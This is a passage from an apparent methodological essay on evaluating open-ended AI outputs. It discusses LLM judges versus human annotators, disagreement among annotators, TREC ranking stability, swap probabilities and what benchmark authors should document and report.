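Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on eleven rating tasks, including whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is fluent. Each judge rated each item ten times under forced-choice instructions and ten times under response-set instructions. The researchers used these ratings to estimate β, the chance that a judge includes the positive option in its response set when it picks the negative option, such as "not toxic", under forced choice. On the fluency task, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across the judges, so they handled open items very differently.

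The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers assumed values of β for the human raters, within the range they had found for the judges, and constructed human response sets from the votes. They then compared how well each judge reproduced the decisions a content filter would make from those sets.

On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. Against the constructed response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the version published at NeurIPS, which covers nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues report a largest gap of 31% across their experiments. Both figures are probably in percentage points, because the earlier version describes a difference of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 as 28%. All the judges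 are now outdated, so the selection method is more interesting than the ranking.

The constructed response sets are the experiment's weak point. Within each task, β is the same for every item. If a share p of raters voted "toxic" and β is 0.3, the share who would accept "toxic" is

p + 0.3 × (1 − p).

This gives 30% for any comment that nobody called toxic, whether it is a sarcastic insult or a recipe, though real people would surely accept "toxic" more often for the insult. A filter that removes a comment when half the raters would accept "toxic" removes any comment that at least 29% voted toxic. In a yes-or-no task, the constructed sets therefore add no information to the votes and only lower the cutoff. The experiment is good evidence that the best judge depends on how cautious the filter is, and that agreement with the majority label can hide this. How people would fill in response sets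 for these comments is still unknown.

Selecting judges with forced-choice labels didn't always work badly. On one inference task, the judge with the highest kappa also estimated the label's frequency best. Keeping all the votes, rather than just the majority label, also recovered much of the loss. Selecting judges by one measure of the distance between the judge's and the humans' answer distributions worked almost as well as using response sets, until the assumed β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. This is useful for teams that already have forced-choice data, because they don't need to collect more.

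If a team can collect more data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people answer both kinds of question on a small subset of the sample. In their experiment, 100 items were enough to select judges nearly as well as with complete response sets. That may be optimistic, because 100 items are more informative when β is the same for every item in a task.

### How judges do where people differ

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more ratings per item than most studies do. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests based on what people had sent to a chatbot, such as one for a metaphor about time. For 50 of these requests, they collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 15 responses, and 25 preferences for each of 10 pairs of responses. This makes 31,250 annotations in all.

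Having 25 annotators makes it possible to recognise a disputed item. If people in general are evenly split between two responses, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, but 25 almost never will.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from four LLM judges, six reward models (trained to predict what people prefer) and 56 ordinary language models. The ordinary models' scores measured how predictable each response was to the model. All three kinds of score correlated less with the human averages on the responses that people disagreed about most. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the ordinary models, the correlation was 0.38 over all 750 responses, 0.15 over the 123 most disputed and 0.03 over the 105 most disputed.

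Any imperfect score would show some of this drop. When a response's ratings range from 1 to 5, their average falls near the middle, so disputed responses tend to have similar averages, which leaves less variation for the score to track. If those averages are half as spread out and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.38 falls to 0.20 without the model handling disputed responses any worse. With 105 responses, the margin of error is also about 0.2, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.03 means little. The narrower spread of averages also explains why the judges and reward models did worse on responses of similar average quality.

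The average also hides disagreement about a response. If 12 people give a response a 5 and 13 give it a 1, the average is 2.92, and if all 25 give it a 3, the average is 3. A judge that gives both responses a 3 looks excellent, even though it has missed the sharp split over the first. Jiang and colleagues had a fair reason to use the average, since reward models also assign each response a single score in training, but comparing a judge's scores with averages can't show whether it detects such splits.

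Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, compared LLM judges with human annotators on conversations written by professional script writers. Their benchmark, UPHELD, has models write the next turn of a conversation. Five annotators then compare the model's turn with the script writer's, for content and style, and decide whether the model's turn is a reasonable reply. The annotators' average kappa was 0.33. The researchers grouped the items by how many annotators gave the most common score and measured how often an LLM judge gave that score too.

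| Annotators behind the most common score | Human agreement | Judge, scale of 1 to 5 | Judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The yes-or-no judge fell from 0.93 to about 0.76 as the annotators' support for the label weakened. We can hardly expect a judge to reproduce a score that three of five annotators didn't give. Even ROUGE-L, a simple measure of the word sequences that two texts share, correlated better with the content scores where all five annotators agreed (0.68) than where only two did (0.56). The items with full agreement are probably also easier, since annotators agreed most about two kinds of planted reply, random text and rewordings of the script writer's own turn.

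The two judge columns support opposite conclusions about whether the judge is as good as a person. Where only two annotators agree, the yes-or-no judge is far above the human figure of 0.47 and the five-point judge is well below it, but matching is easier with two options than with five.

Skewed labels may also help the yes-or-no judge. A second version, which also explained its answers, scored almost the same (0.92 with full agreement and 0.72 with two annotators). According to the published prompt, however, that version judged whether a turn sounded natural and human, not whether two turns had the same content. Over the whole test set, its correlation with the human content scores was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the first version. If a judge matches the label 92% of the time while answering a different question, the same answer is probably correct for most items.

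The most worrying number in the table is 0.63, the share of replies on which the five-point judge matched the annotators when all five had given the same score. Some of the misses may be off by only one point, but disagreement among the annotators can't explain them.

### A judge can agree and still be too generous

Agreement measures how often a judge and a person give the same score, or how close their scores are. It is a poor measure of whether the judge's scores are too high overall. Suppose annotators A and B give the same score to 70 of 100 findings. B scores 15 of the others one point higher than A does and 15 one point lower, so their averages are identical. A judge matches A on 75 findings and scores the other 25 one point higher. The judge agrees with A more often than B does, but its average is 0.25 points higher than theirs.

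TraceDance, a benchmark with a panel of LLM judges, appears to have this problem. Kappa was 0.40 between the panel and humans and 0.31 between two humans, so on agreement alone the panel looks better than a second human rater. But the panel's mean score was 2.46 and the humans' was 1.68, so anyone using the panel to measure output quality would overstate the human score by almost half.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem on the fluency task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge by one common forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human estimate of how many summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error was 28 percentage points larger. This result is firmer than the one on toxicity because it uses the human votes directly, without assuming any response sets.

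A judge can also have high raw agreement and about the right average but a kappa of zero. This could happen if it always gave the same score and people happened to favour that score. One judge on InsightBench, a benchmark for insights drawn from data, reportedly kept returning the example score from its own prompt. A quick look at the scores would also reveal this problem.

### Is matching human agreement good enough?

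Benchmark authors often defend a judge by saying that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The automated grader in *GDPval*, for example, came within about five percentage points of that rate. This defence has some merit, because no judge can match every annotator when annotators disagree, and a judge shouldn't fail for not guessing who would rate an item. If the realistic alternative is to hire one more annotator, a judge that agrees with the others as often as that annotator would may be just as useful, and it is much cheaper.

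However, a judge can agree with a person more than two people agree with each other, because both people's errors lower their agreement. Suppose each annotator's scores combine a view that all of them share with individual noise, and two annotators' scores correlate at 0.31. Each annotator's scores then correlate with the shared view at √0.31 ≈ 0.56. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would also correlate with each annotator at 0.56. If the kappas from TraceDance behave roughly like correlations with one human at a time, the panel's correlation with the shared view is about 0.40/√0.31 ≈ 0.72. That would make the panel better than a single human at telling good outputs from bad ones, despite its generous scores.

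This calculation assumes a shared view. If the disagreement is legitimate human label variation, such as between maintainers who want to hear about costs and controllers who don't, the best possible judge on this measure reflects a compromise view that neither group holds.

Human agreement also becomes an easier standard for a judge to meet as the annotation gets worse. If annotators rush through the logs, they will agree less with each other, and a mediocre judge can then appear to match human performance. A team needs some evidence that its annotators worked carefully before it uses their agreement as the standard.

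A single automated judge also replaces many annotators. If ten annotators share the work and one dislikes findings about costs, that affects about a tenth of the findings. An automated judge with the same tendency applies it to every finding from every system, and adding more findings doesn't average it out.

Judges also make many random errors, which are easier to deal with. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges often give the same output different scores when they grade it again, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. A judge that matched human agreement in one run may not do so in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct any tendency to score too generously.

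So matching human agreement is a reasonable minimum for a judge that stands in for one annotator among several, provided that its average score is also about right. The refund team can learn more from the 15 findings on which its judge missed the majority label. If all five annotators agreed on 12 of them, the judge is making mistakes that no annotator made. If all five agreed on only two, the judge is mostly siding with a minority, and the team should check whether it is always the same minority.

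## When comparisons between systems hold despite disputed labels

An absolute finding is a statement of how good a system is, such as "80% of its findings are valid". A relative finding is that one system does better than another under the same references and judges. Incomplete lists and disputed labels can make absolute findings badly wrong, so benchmark authors are often advised to report only relative ones. Search engine researchers have followed this advice for decades. In the slides on retrieval evaluation, Voorhees says absolute scores are not meaningful because they change whenever the assessor changes. On this view, disagreement about relevance matters only if it changes the comparison between systems.

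The advice works when the flaws in the references affect every system alike, which benchmark authors usually assume without checking.

### The shared-error argument

Suppose the scoring distorts every system's score in the same way:

measured score = a + b × true score.

Here a is a fixed amount that the scoring adds or subtracts, for example because a judge is too generous. The factor b stretches or shrinks the scores. When the references are a random sample of the valid findings, b for precision is their coverage. If all systems share the same a and b, then a cancels out of any comparison:

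measured lead = b × true lead.

If each system's measured score is a + b × its true precision, with the same a and b for every system, the better system gets the higher score as long as b is positive. For example, if two systems have true precisions of 0.70 and 0.60, and the reference list contains half of each system's valid findings, they score 0.35 and 0.30. The order is correct, but the lead shrinks from 10 points to 5. If a generous judge also added 0.20 to both scores, they would be 0.55 and 0.50, and the better system would look 10% better instead of 17%. A team that doesn't know a and b can therefore report which system is ahead but not by how much.

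The argument fails when b differs between systems. Suppose System C mostly reports obvious problems and System D mostly reports obscure ones, as Systems X and Y did earlier, except that D is more precise than C.

| | True precision | Share of its valid findings on the list | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 0.60 | 60% | 0.36 |
| System D | 0.80 | 35% | 0.28 |

D's true precision is 20 points higher, but its measured score is 8 points lower. To tie, D would need 45% of its valid findings to be on the list. When two systems are close, a small difference in coverage is enough to reverse their ranking. A system with a true precision of 0.70 and 50% coverage scores 0.350, and one with 0.68 and 52% coverage scores 0.354.

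The order of the systems' averages can also reverse when all systems share the same b on each task but b varies between tasks. Suppose the references cover 90% of every system's valid findings on one task and 30% on another.

| | Task 1: true, measured | Task 2: true, measured | Average: true, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 0.80, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.42 |
| System F | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.27 | 0.70, 0.36 |

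The ranking of the systems is correct on each task but wrong on average, because the task with the more complete list counts three times as much as the other. This can happen only if different systems do better on different tasks.

### Evidence from search engines

The best evidence that rankings hold despite disputed labels comes from TREC, a yearly evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Research groups test their search engines on the same documents and topics. Each topic is a written statement of what someone wants to find, and a run is one engine's results for all the topics.

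Nobody can judge millions of documents for every topic, so the organisers pool the top results from each run, often the first 100. They sort the pool by document number, so the assessor can't tell which engine returned a document or how highly it ranked. One assessor then judges every document in the pool, and any document outside it counts as not relevant.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether the choice of assessor matters. The study collected three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics. The assessors disagreed a lot. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment, reports that the overlap in the original study (the share of judgments the assessors had in common) was around 0.4. Voorhees then ranked the runs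 repeatedly, using different combinations of the three sets.

The rankings hardly changed. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on the experiment, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938. Ignoring ties, two rankings put (1 − tau)/2 of the pairs in opposite order, so only about 3% of pairs swapped. The result was similar with other topics, measures and types of assessor, and with group judgments instead of individual ones. For a question-answering task, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a correlation of 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges.

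Averaging over topics explains much of this stability. Suppose one engine is truly better by 0.05 on every topic, and an assessor's quirks typically shift the measured gap on a topic by 0.20 in either direction. The better engine then scores higher on only 60% of single topics. Over 50 topics, the typical shift in the average falls to 0.20/√50 ≈ 0.03, and the better engine scores higher 96% of the time.

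This works only if the assessors' quirks are unrelated to the engines, as plain mistakes mostly are. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson looked for near-identical documents that TREC assessors had judged for the same topic. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, 15% to 24% had conflicting labels, depending on the collection. Different tastes can't explain why an assessor would contradict themselves about nearly the same text. Because assessors don't know which engine returned a document, such mistakes are about as likely to hurt one engine as another.

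Voorhees's experiment changed the judges but not the pool, so it provides strong evidence about subjectivity but little about incompleteness. On incompleteness, Voorhees cites a 1998 study in which Zobel found that the relevant documents missing from TREC's pools were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. In terms of the formula, b was nearly the same for all systems but varied by task, which leaves only the milder problem with averages.

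Results from newer collections have been less reassuring. During the pandemic, NIST hurriedly built a collection of COVID-19 research in several rounds. Voorhees reports in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that when the second round's judgments were added to the first's, the first-round runs, ranked by the precision of their top five results, kept almost the same order (tau = 0.945), but one run moved 33 places. With 143 runs there are 10,153 pairs, and a tau of 0.945 means that fewer than 300 of them swapped. At least 33 of those swaps involved that one run, so its developers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a benchmark that looked very stable overall.

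Adding more references can make a comparison worse. To save money, NIST tried a method that sends assessors more documents from whichever runs have produced relevant ones so far. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, one run had 98 of them in its top 100. In a simulation with a budget of about 300 judgments per topic, roughly a third of the relevant documents found came from that run, which put the other runs at a disadvantage. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one.

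Stable comparisons are easier to achieve for search results than for reports. A TREC pool contains hundreds of judged documents per topic, whereas a reference list may contain eight findings. Search engines also draw on one fixed collection, so they often return the same documents, while two reports on the same logs can have little in common.

### A modern collection, judged again

Parry and colleagues tested whether the old result still holds for a widely used collection from 2019. Its 43 topics are short queries from a search engine's logs, without the longer descriptions that TREC's assessors used to get. Its documents are short passages, which assessors graded on four levels instead of two. Eight retrieval researchers judged the passages again, with two researchers per topic.

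The judgments of the original assessor and the two new annotators had an overlap of 0.15. This was lower than in earlier studies, mostly because the judgments used four grades. When Parry and colleagues merged the grades into relevant and not relevant, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.48. The missing descriptions also caused disagreement. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types, and rejected almost every passage.

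The ranking of systems again stayed mostly the same. Tau was 0.897 when the researchers mixed original and new judgments, and 0.879 when they used only new ones, so 5% to 6% of system pairs swapped order. Both values are close to the 0.890 they list for Voorhees's study. Scores were generally lower under the new judgments, as expected from the shared-error argument if the new annotators were stricter.

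However, the exceptions were mostly among the newest systems. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly in the ranking. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose. For a gap of a given size, comparisons between LLM-based systems and older neural ones were the least stable.

Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on this collection have overfitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. This is plausible, since developers often train new models to imitate the highest-scoring existing ones. But the fall of the GPT-4o runs is weak evidence for it. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order of the passages it receives, and the runs were more stable when a better search engine supplied the passages. That sensitivity could explain a poor result, but not why the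 result was worse under the new judgments. Whatever the cause, the new judgments affected these systems differently from the rest, so the shared-error argument doesn't apply to them.

### The human ceiling

In the same study, the researchers scored the new annotators as if they were search engines, ranking the passages by the annotators' grades and evaluating that order against the original judgments. They used nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards putting the most relevant passages at the top of the first ten results. Ranking by the two annotators' average grades scored 0.81, while the best systems score between 0.78 and 0.80 when given good search results to reorder.

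To get a perfect score, a system would have to agree with the original assessor about everything, and even other competent people don't. Parry and colleagues therefore suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may only be fitting one assessor's preferences, and that the collection may soon stop being useful for comparing the best systems.

With 43 topics, the ceiling of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.05. It also depends on how many annotators contribute. Taking the lower of the two grades for each passage gave 0.76, taking the higher gave 0.79, and averaging them gave 0.81. Averaging ten people's grades would probably come closer to what most readers want and score higher. A system that has learned from many people's preferences could therefore score above 0.81 by being better, without imitating anyone's quirks.

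The ceiling also applies only to the top results. Among the judged passages, the annotators' first 100 contained 86% of the relevant ones, compared with 67% for the two LLM-based systems. Part of that lead arose because the annotators had read the passages they were sorting.

A team can test whether a score above the ceiling is real by scoring the system against references from people whose judgments weren't used to develop it. If its lead over other systems disappears, the system had fitted the original references.

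For lists of findings, the equivalent ceiling is one annotator's score against another's list. For the two refund annotators, A and B, it is an F1 of 0.36. A system that scores 0.55 against A's list may be more thorough than B, or it may just report the same kinds of findings as A. Scoring both the system and A against B's list would help distinguish these explanations.

### Stable over a test set, unreliable on one task

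TREC now also evaluates written answers. In its track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems search a large collection and write an answer of up to 400 words based on what they find. Assessors list "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain, and mark some of them as vital. The main score, a form of recall against a reference list, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

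In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could write the nuggets and decide which answers contained them. They compared the LLM's scores for 45 runs with scores based on human work, using two sets of topics. People edited nuggets the LLM had drafted for one set and wrote their own for the other, then checked the answers in both sets.

| | Edited nuggets, 36 topics | Human-written nuggets, 20 topics |
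|---|---|---|
| Tau between overall rankings | 0.887 | 0.727 |

Within single topics, tau averaged only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the condition and the exact score. If ties are ignored, the two methods therefore put 23% to 32% of pairs in opposite order on a typical topic, compared with about 6% over the 36 topics. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method can rank systems but is inadequate for finding what went wrong in a particular answer.

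The lower correlation with human-written nuggets comes partly from having fewer topics. When the comparison used only 20 of the topics with edited nuggets, tau fell from 0.887 to 0.826. The rest of the drop probably reflects the lists, since nuggets that people edit will resemble the LLM's draft. When the LLM used the edited nuggets and only decided which answers contained them, average tau on single topics rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Choosing what belongs on the list causes more disagreement here than matching answers to it.

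The following year's results let us look at individual systems. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) scored 20 runs on 22 topics twice, once with people editing the nuggets and checking the answers, and once with LLMs doing everything.

| Run | Scored by people | Scored by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
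| combined | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| uema2lab_rag_fewdoc | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The last two runs trade places. The LLMs added 1 point to the run that had been 5 points ahead and 11 points to the other, which put the other run 5 points ahead. Among the 20 runs, uema2lab_B4 falls from third place to seventh.

The shared-error formula still describes the overall pattern well. For the 18 runs that scored above 0.10 with people, the best-fitting line is

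LLM score = 0.11 + 0.87 × human score.

Individual runs typically lie about 0.03 above or below this line, and this leftover error causes any reversals in ranking. If two runs each have an error of 0.03, the gap between them has an error of about 0.04. A lead of 10 points in the LLMs' scores would probably survive a switch to human scoring, but a lead of 2 points is very weak evidence that human scoring would rank the runs in the same order.

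A high correlation across all systems can also hide disagreement about the best ones, because almost any scoring method can tell a good system from a broken one. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Clarke and Dietz that compared automatic and manual rankings of 75 systems. Tau was 0.89 over all 75 but only 0.51 among the top 20, where about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite order. Someone choosing among the leading systems therefore needs the correlation for those systems. It may not be much lower, since Li and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for their own method when they kept only the highest-priority runs, though these weren't chosen for being the best.

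### Agreeing on the best and not on the rest

Two people who read the same reports may agree on only part of a ranking. *ANALYSISBANK* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes financial reports using patterns of analysis taken from expert reports. Two annotators each read 30 sets of three reports and ranked the reports in each set by how insightful they were, without knowing which system had written which. Each set had one report from AnalysisBank, one from the best simple prompting method and one from Buffer of Thoughts, which reuses templates for whole reports.

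| | Sets on which the annotators agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best report | 20 of 30 | 10 |
| Middle report | 11 of 30 | 10 |
| Worst report | 15 of 30 | 10 |
| Whole ranking | 10 of 30 | 5 |

In the 20 sets where the annotators chose the same winner, they agreed on the order of the other two reports 10 times, the number expected by chance. The data therefore support a claim about which report is best, but hardly any claim about which comes second. A leaderboard that shows first, second and third place makes all three look equally certain.

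Even the claim about which system writes the best report depends on the kind of report. For reports on company earnings, the annotators preferred AnalysisBank to Buffer of Thoughts in all 30 votes. For daily market reports, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which is too close to an even split to establish a winner.

The same study shows how a comparison between systems can hold even when annotators disagree about individual items. Two annotators labeled 277 claims from the reports and often disagreed about which were novel (kappa = 0.25). Yet they marked 15.3% of AnalysisBank's claims as novel, compared with 1.7% of the baseline's, a difference with a confidence interval of about 9 to 18 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore use rates for whole reports, rather than labels on single claims, as their unit of evaluation.

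The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. AnalysisBank's rate is nine times the baseline's under the human labels, while the improvement was 1.7 to 3.7 times under the LLM judge in the main experiments. The human sample covered only ten inputs, and a ratio is very unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero.

### Testing whether a ranking can be trusted

When systems have different errors, the measured lead has two parts:

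measured lead = b × true lead + difference between the two systems' errors.

The order is correct if the better system's true lead is larger than the difference between the two systems' scoring errors. A ranking is therefore more reliable when the true lead is large or the errors are similar. This gives five conditions for trusting a ranking, and a team can test each of them.

| Condition | Test |
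|---|---|
| The references cover each system's valid findings about equally well | Have annotators judge a sample of each system's unmatched findings, and rescore without the references that only one system contributed |
| The lead is larger than the effect of changing annotators | Rescore with other annotators' references and count the swaps |
| Readers with different purposes would choose the same system | Rescore separately for each group of readers |
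| The lead doesn't come from a few tasks | Rescore on random halves of the tasks |
| The judge doesn't favour one of the systems | Rescore with a judge from another model family |

TREC has a version of the first test called "leave out uniques". The organisers remove the relevant documents that only one team found, rank all the runs again and see how far that team's runs fall. A large fall means equally good runs from a new team would have been at a disadvantage. The last test matters because developers often use the same LLM to write outputs and to grade them. Li and colleagues warn that this can inflate scores.

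How a benchmark combines its scores can also determine how systems rank, as with the code-review tools whose F1 rankings differed between sets of references. If two reasonable measures rank different systems first, the team has to say which measure matches what its users need.

### Counting swaps

The second test takes the most work, because at least some tasks need references from several people. Suppose the team compares Systems G and H on three sets of logs, and annotators A and B have each written references for all three. The table shows G's lead over H in recall.

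| | Scored against A's list | Scored against B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Logs 1 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Logs 2 | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Logs 3 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

If A had written all the references, G would have won by an average of almost 5 points. But chance determined which annotator did the work, and either A or B could have handled any of the three sets, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible benchmarks. G wins on five of them and H on three, so the *swap probability* is 3/8, or 0.375. The maximum is 0.5, which would mean that a random choice of annotators makes each system equally likely to win. At 0.375, the team shouldn't claim that either system is better.

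Real benchmarks have too many combinations of labels to list. With three annotators and 43 topics, there are 3^43 ways to choose one annotator per topic, so Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 at random and counted how often each pair of systems swapped order. This takes almost no extra work once the judgments exist. It also shows how much the comparison depends on whose labels are used, which ordinary error bars usually leave out because they reflect the choice of tasks and treat the references as fixed.

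A low swap probability can hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, each with one reference list by a maintainer and one by a controller. G leads by 0.06 on every task when scored against the maintainers' lists, while H leads by 0.02 on every task when scored against the controllers' lists. A random mixture contains about half of each, so G leads by about 0.02 on average, and H wins in fewer than one mixture in a thousand. The ranking looks almost perfectly stable even though H is better according to every controller's list.

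So the team should also score the systems separately for each group. If both groups prefer G, the team can report that G is better without settling whose references are right. If the groups prefer different systems, both rankings are correct, and collecting more annotations won't produce a single ranking.

### What choosing between two outputs solves

Since only the ranking of systems seems reliable, a team could skip the references and ask people which of two reports they prefer. Nobody then has to list every valid finding in advance, so an unexpected but correct finding can count in a report's favour. It also doesn't matter whether an annotator is strict or generous with scores, because the same person judges both reports and the term a in the formula cancels.

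Some incompleteness remains, though. Readers who don't know about the date problem in the refund logs can't penalise a report for leaving it out. They may also prefer a report with a convincing but false finding unless they check the logs. The gaps are now in what each reader knows, rather than in a written list that others can inspect and extend.

Preferences between reports are also subjective. In AnalysisBank's study, the two annotators made the same choice in 90% of comparisons between AnalysisBank and simple prompting, but in only 70% of comparisons between AnalysisBank and Buffer of Thoughts. Preferences are most reliable when one report is clearly better, which is when a team least needs them.

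With three reports, preferences may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose the three people from the refund example rank reports 1, 2 and 3 as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
| Controller | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 1 |
| Payment engineer | Report 3 | Report 1 | Report 2 |

Two of the three people prefer report 1 to report 2, two prefer report 2 to report 3, and two prefer report 3 to report 1. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the team first compared reports 1 and 2, and then compared the winner with report 3, it would choose report 3. If it started with reports 2 and 3, it would choose report 1.

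Comparing every system with the same opponent avoids such circles, but it may not separate the systems if the judges find that opponent too weak. Yang and colleagues had LLM judges compare generated reports with ones by human experts. With GPT-5.1 writing about company earnings, all four methods won or tied at least 99% of the time, although the share of claims that the LLM judge considered novel ranged from 7% to 17% across the methods. The judges would have had to compare the four methods' reports with each other to rank the methods by preference.

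## What benchmark authors should document and report

Only a benchmark's authors have the information needed to estimate its reference list's coverage or to test whether different annotators would reverse the ranking of two systems. They can easily record most of this information while building the benchmark, but it is nearly impossible to reconstruct once the annotators have left and nobody remembers why the list stopped where it did.

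### What authors report now

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, which they narrowed to 522 using GPT-4o mini. A team of 29 experts then excluded 77 of these and answered a fixed set of questions about each remaining paper, such as how its authors had chosen the tasks and compared the results.

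Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. This figure isn't specific to open-ended tasks. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17% used an LLM judge and 13% used human ratings. The review therefore doesn't show how often open-ended benchmarks come with uncertainty estimates, or how often those estimates include uncertainty from annotators.

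The review's own documentation is a good example. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Across 30 questions, they agreed 68% of the time on average, with an average agreement coefficient of 0.52. Agreement varied widely by question. The reviewers agreed on 95% of papers about whether scoring requires access to a model's internals, but on only 54% about whether a paper explicitly defines what it measures, where the coefficient was 0.07.

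The review's main results include the finding that 78% of the benchmarks define what they measure, which depends on that second question. Two people who answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on 66% of papers, so the reviewers did no better than chance. Readers can see this only because Bean and colleagues published agreement figures for individual questions. They give no such figure for the question behind the 16%, though it is probably easier to check whether a paper contains confidence intervals than whether it defines a concept.

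### Documenting the references

Authors should publish seven facts about their reference annotations. For the refund agent, they would be:

- Who wrote the references, what their jobs are, and whether a model drafted any of the text. People notice what their work has taught them to look for, so a list by two maintainers probably has gaps where a controller would have looked. References drafted by a model may favour systems that work in a similar way.
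- Which reader the findings are for. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a system that left out the finding about order histories made a mistake.
- The exact instructions, with any examples and later changes. The instructions should settle how minor a finding can be and when two findings count as one.
- How many people read each log, and whether they worked separately. Two people who discuss the logs as they read produce a single list, so readers can't estimate coverage from the overlap.
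- When the annotators stopped, and why. "The budget ran out after 20 hours" suggests larger gaps than "the last two annotators found nothing new". The number of findings that each person added is also useful, because it suggests how many another person would add.
- The estimated coverage, and how the authors arrived at it. Readers need to know the method because estimates based on overlap are usually too high.
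- How the scoring treats unmatched findings. In the earlier example with 40 valid findings, this choice alone changes a system's precision from 0.32 to 0.80.

The list also needs a version number because teams correct mistakes and add findings after release. A recall of 0.50 against 18 references isn't comparable with a recall of 0.50 against 25.

### Documenting the ratings

If annotators rate several dimensions, such as truth and value, authors should report agreement for each one separately. Suppose alpha is 0.80 for whether a finding is true and 0.20 for whether it is valuable. Reporting only the average, 0.50, would lead readers to trust the truth ratings too little and the value ratings too much. Authors should also report how often annotators used each label, because readers need this to interpret kappa.

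Authors should publish every annotator's labels, not just the majority vote or the average. They should give each annotator a code that stays the same across items and state the annotator's role. Readers can then score the systems separately against the maintainers' labels and the controllers' labels, or check whether one person cast most of the dissenting votes.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, released seven sets of labels for the same 90 items. Two sets came from human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, and the rest came from models. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, about three times the kappa between the two human raters. The models agreed far more with each other than with either human rater, so a majority vote over all seven sets would mostly have reproduced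 the labels the models shared. The researchers had also paid the professional team a fixed fee and promised publicly that nobody would change a label to improve agreement with a model.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private, because developers may train models on anything public, even by accident. A team could publish everything for half of the logs and keep the rest private. In a small company, publishing an annotator's role may be enough to identify them, so annotators should agree in advance to what the team will release.

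Authors who score novelty should state what they compared each output with, when, and how they searched. The date matters because a system checked in September could score lower than one with the same ideas checked in March, if someone else published those ideas in between. For the refund agent, "not on the team's issue list of 1 December" is enough if the team keeps a copy of that list.

### Uncertainty from annotators

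If people rate the outputs, the choice of people adds a second error to the one from the choice of items. Suppose three annotators rate the value of the same 100 findings from System G on a scale from 0 to 1. The findings' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the error from having only 100 findings is

0.4 / √100 = 0.04.

Some annotators are also more lenient than others. If annotators' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, using three of them adds an error of

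0.1 / √3 = 0.058.

The two errors are independent, so the total is

√(0.04² + 0.058²) = 0.07.

If System G's average score is 0.70, a 95% confidence interval based on the findings alone runs from 0.62 to 0.78. An interval that accounts for both errors runs from 0.56 to 0.84.

Rating more findings reduces only the first error:

| Findings | Annotators | Ratings | Error from findings | Error from annotators | Total |
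|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
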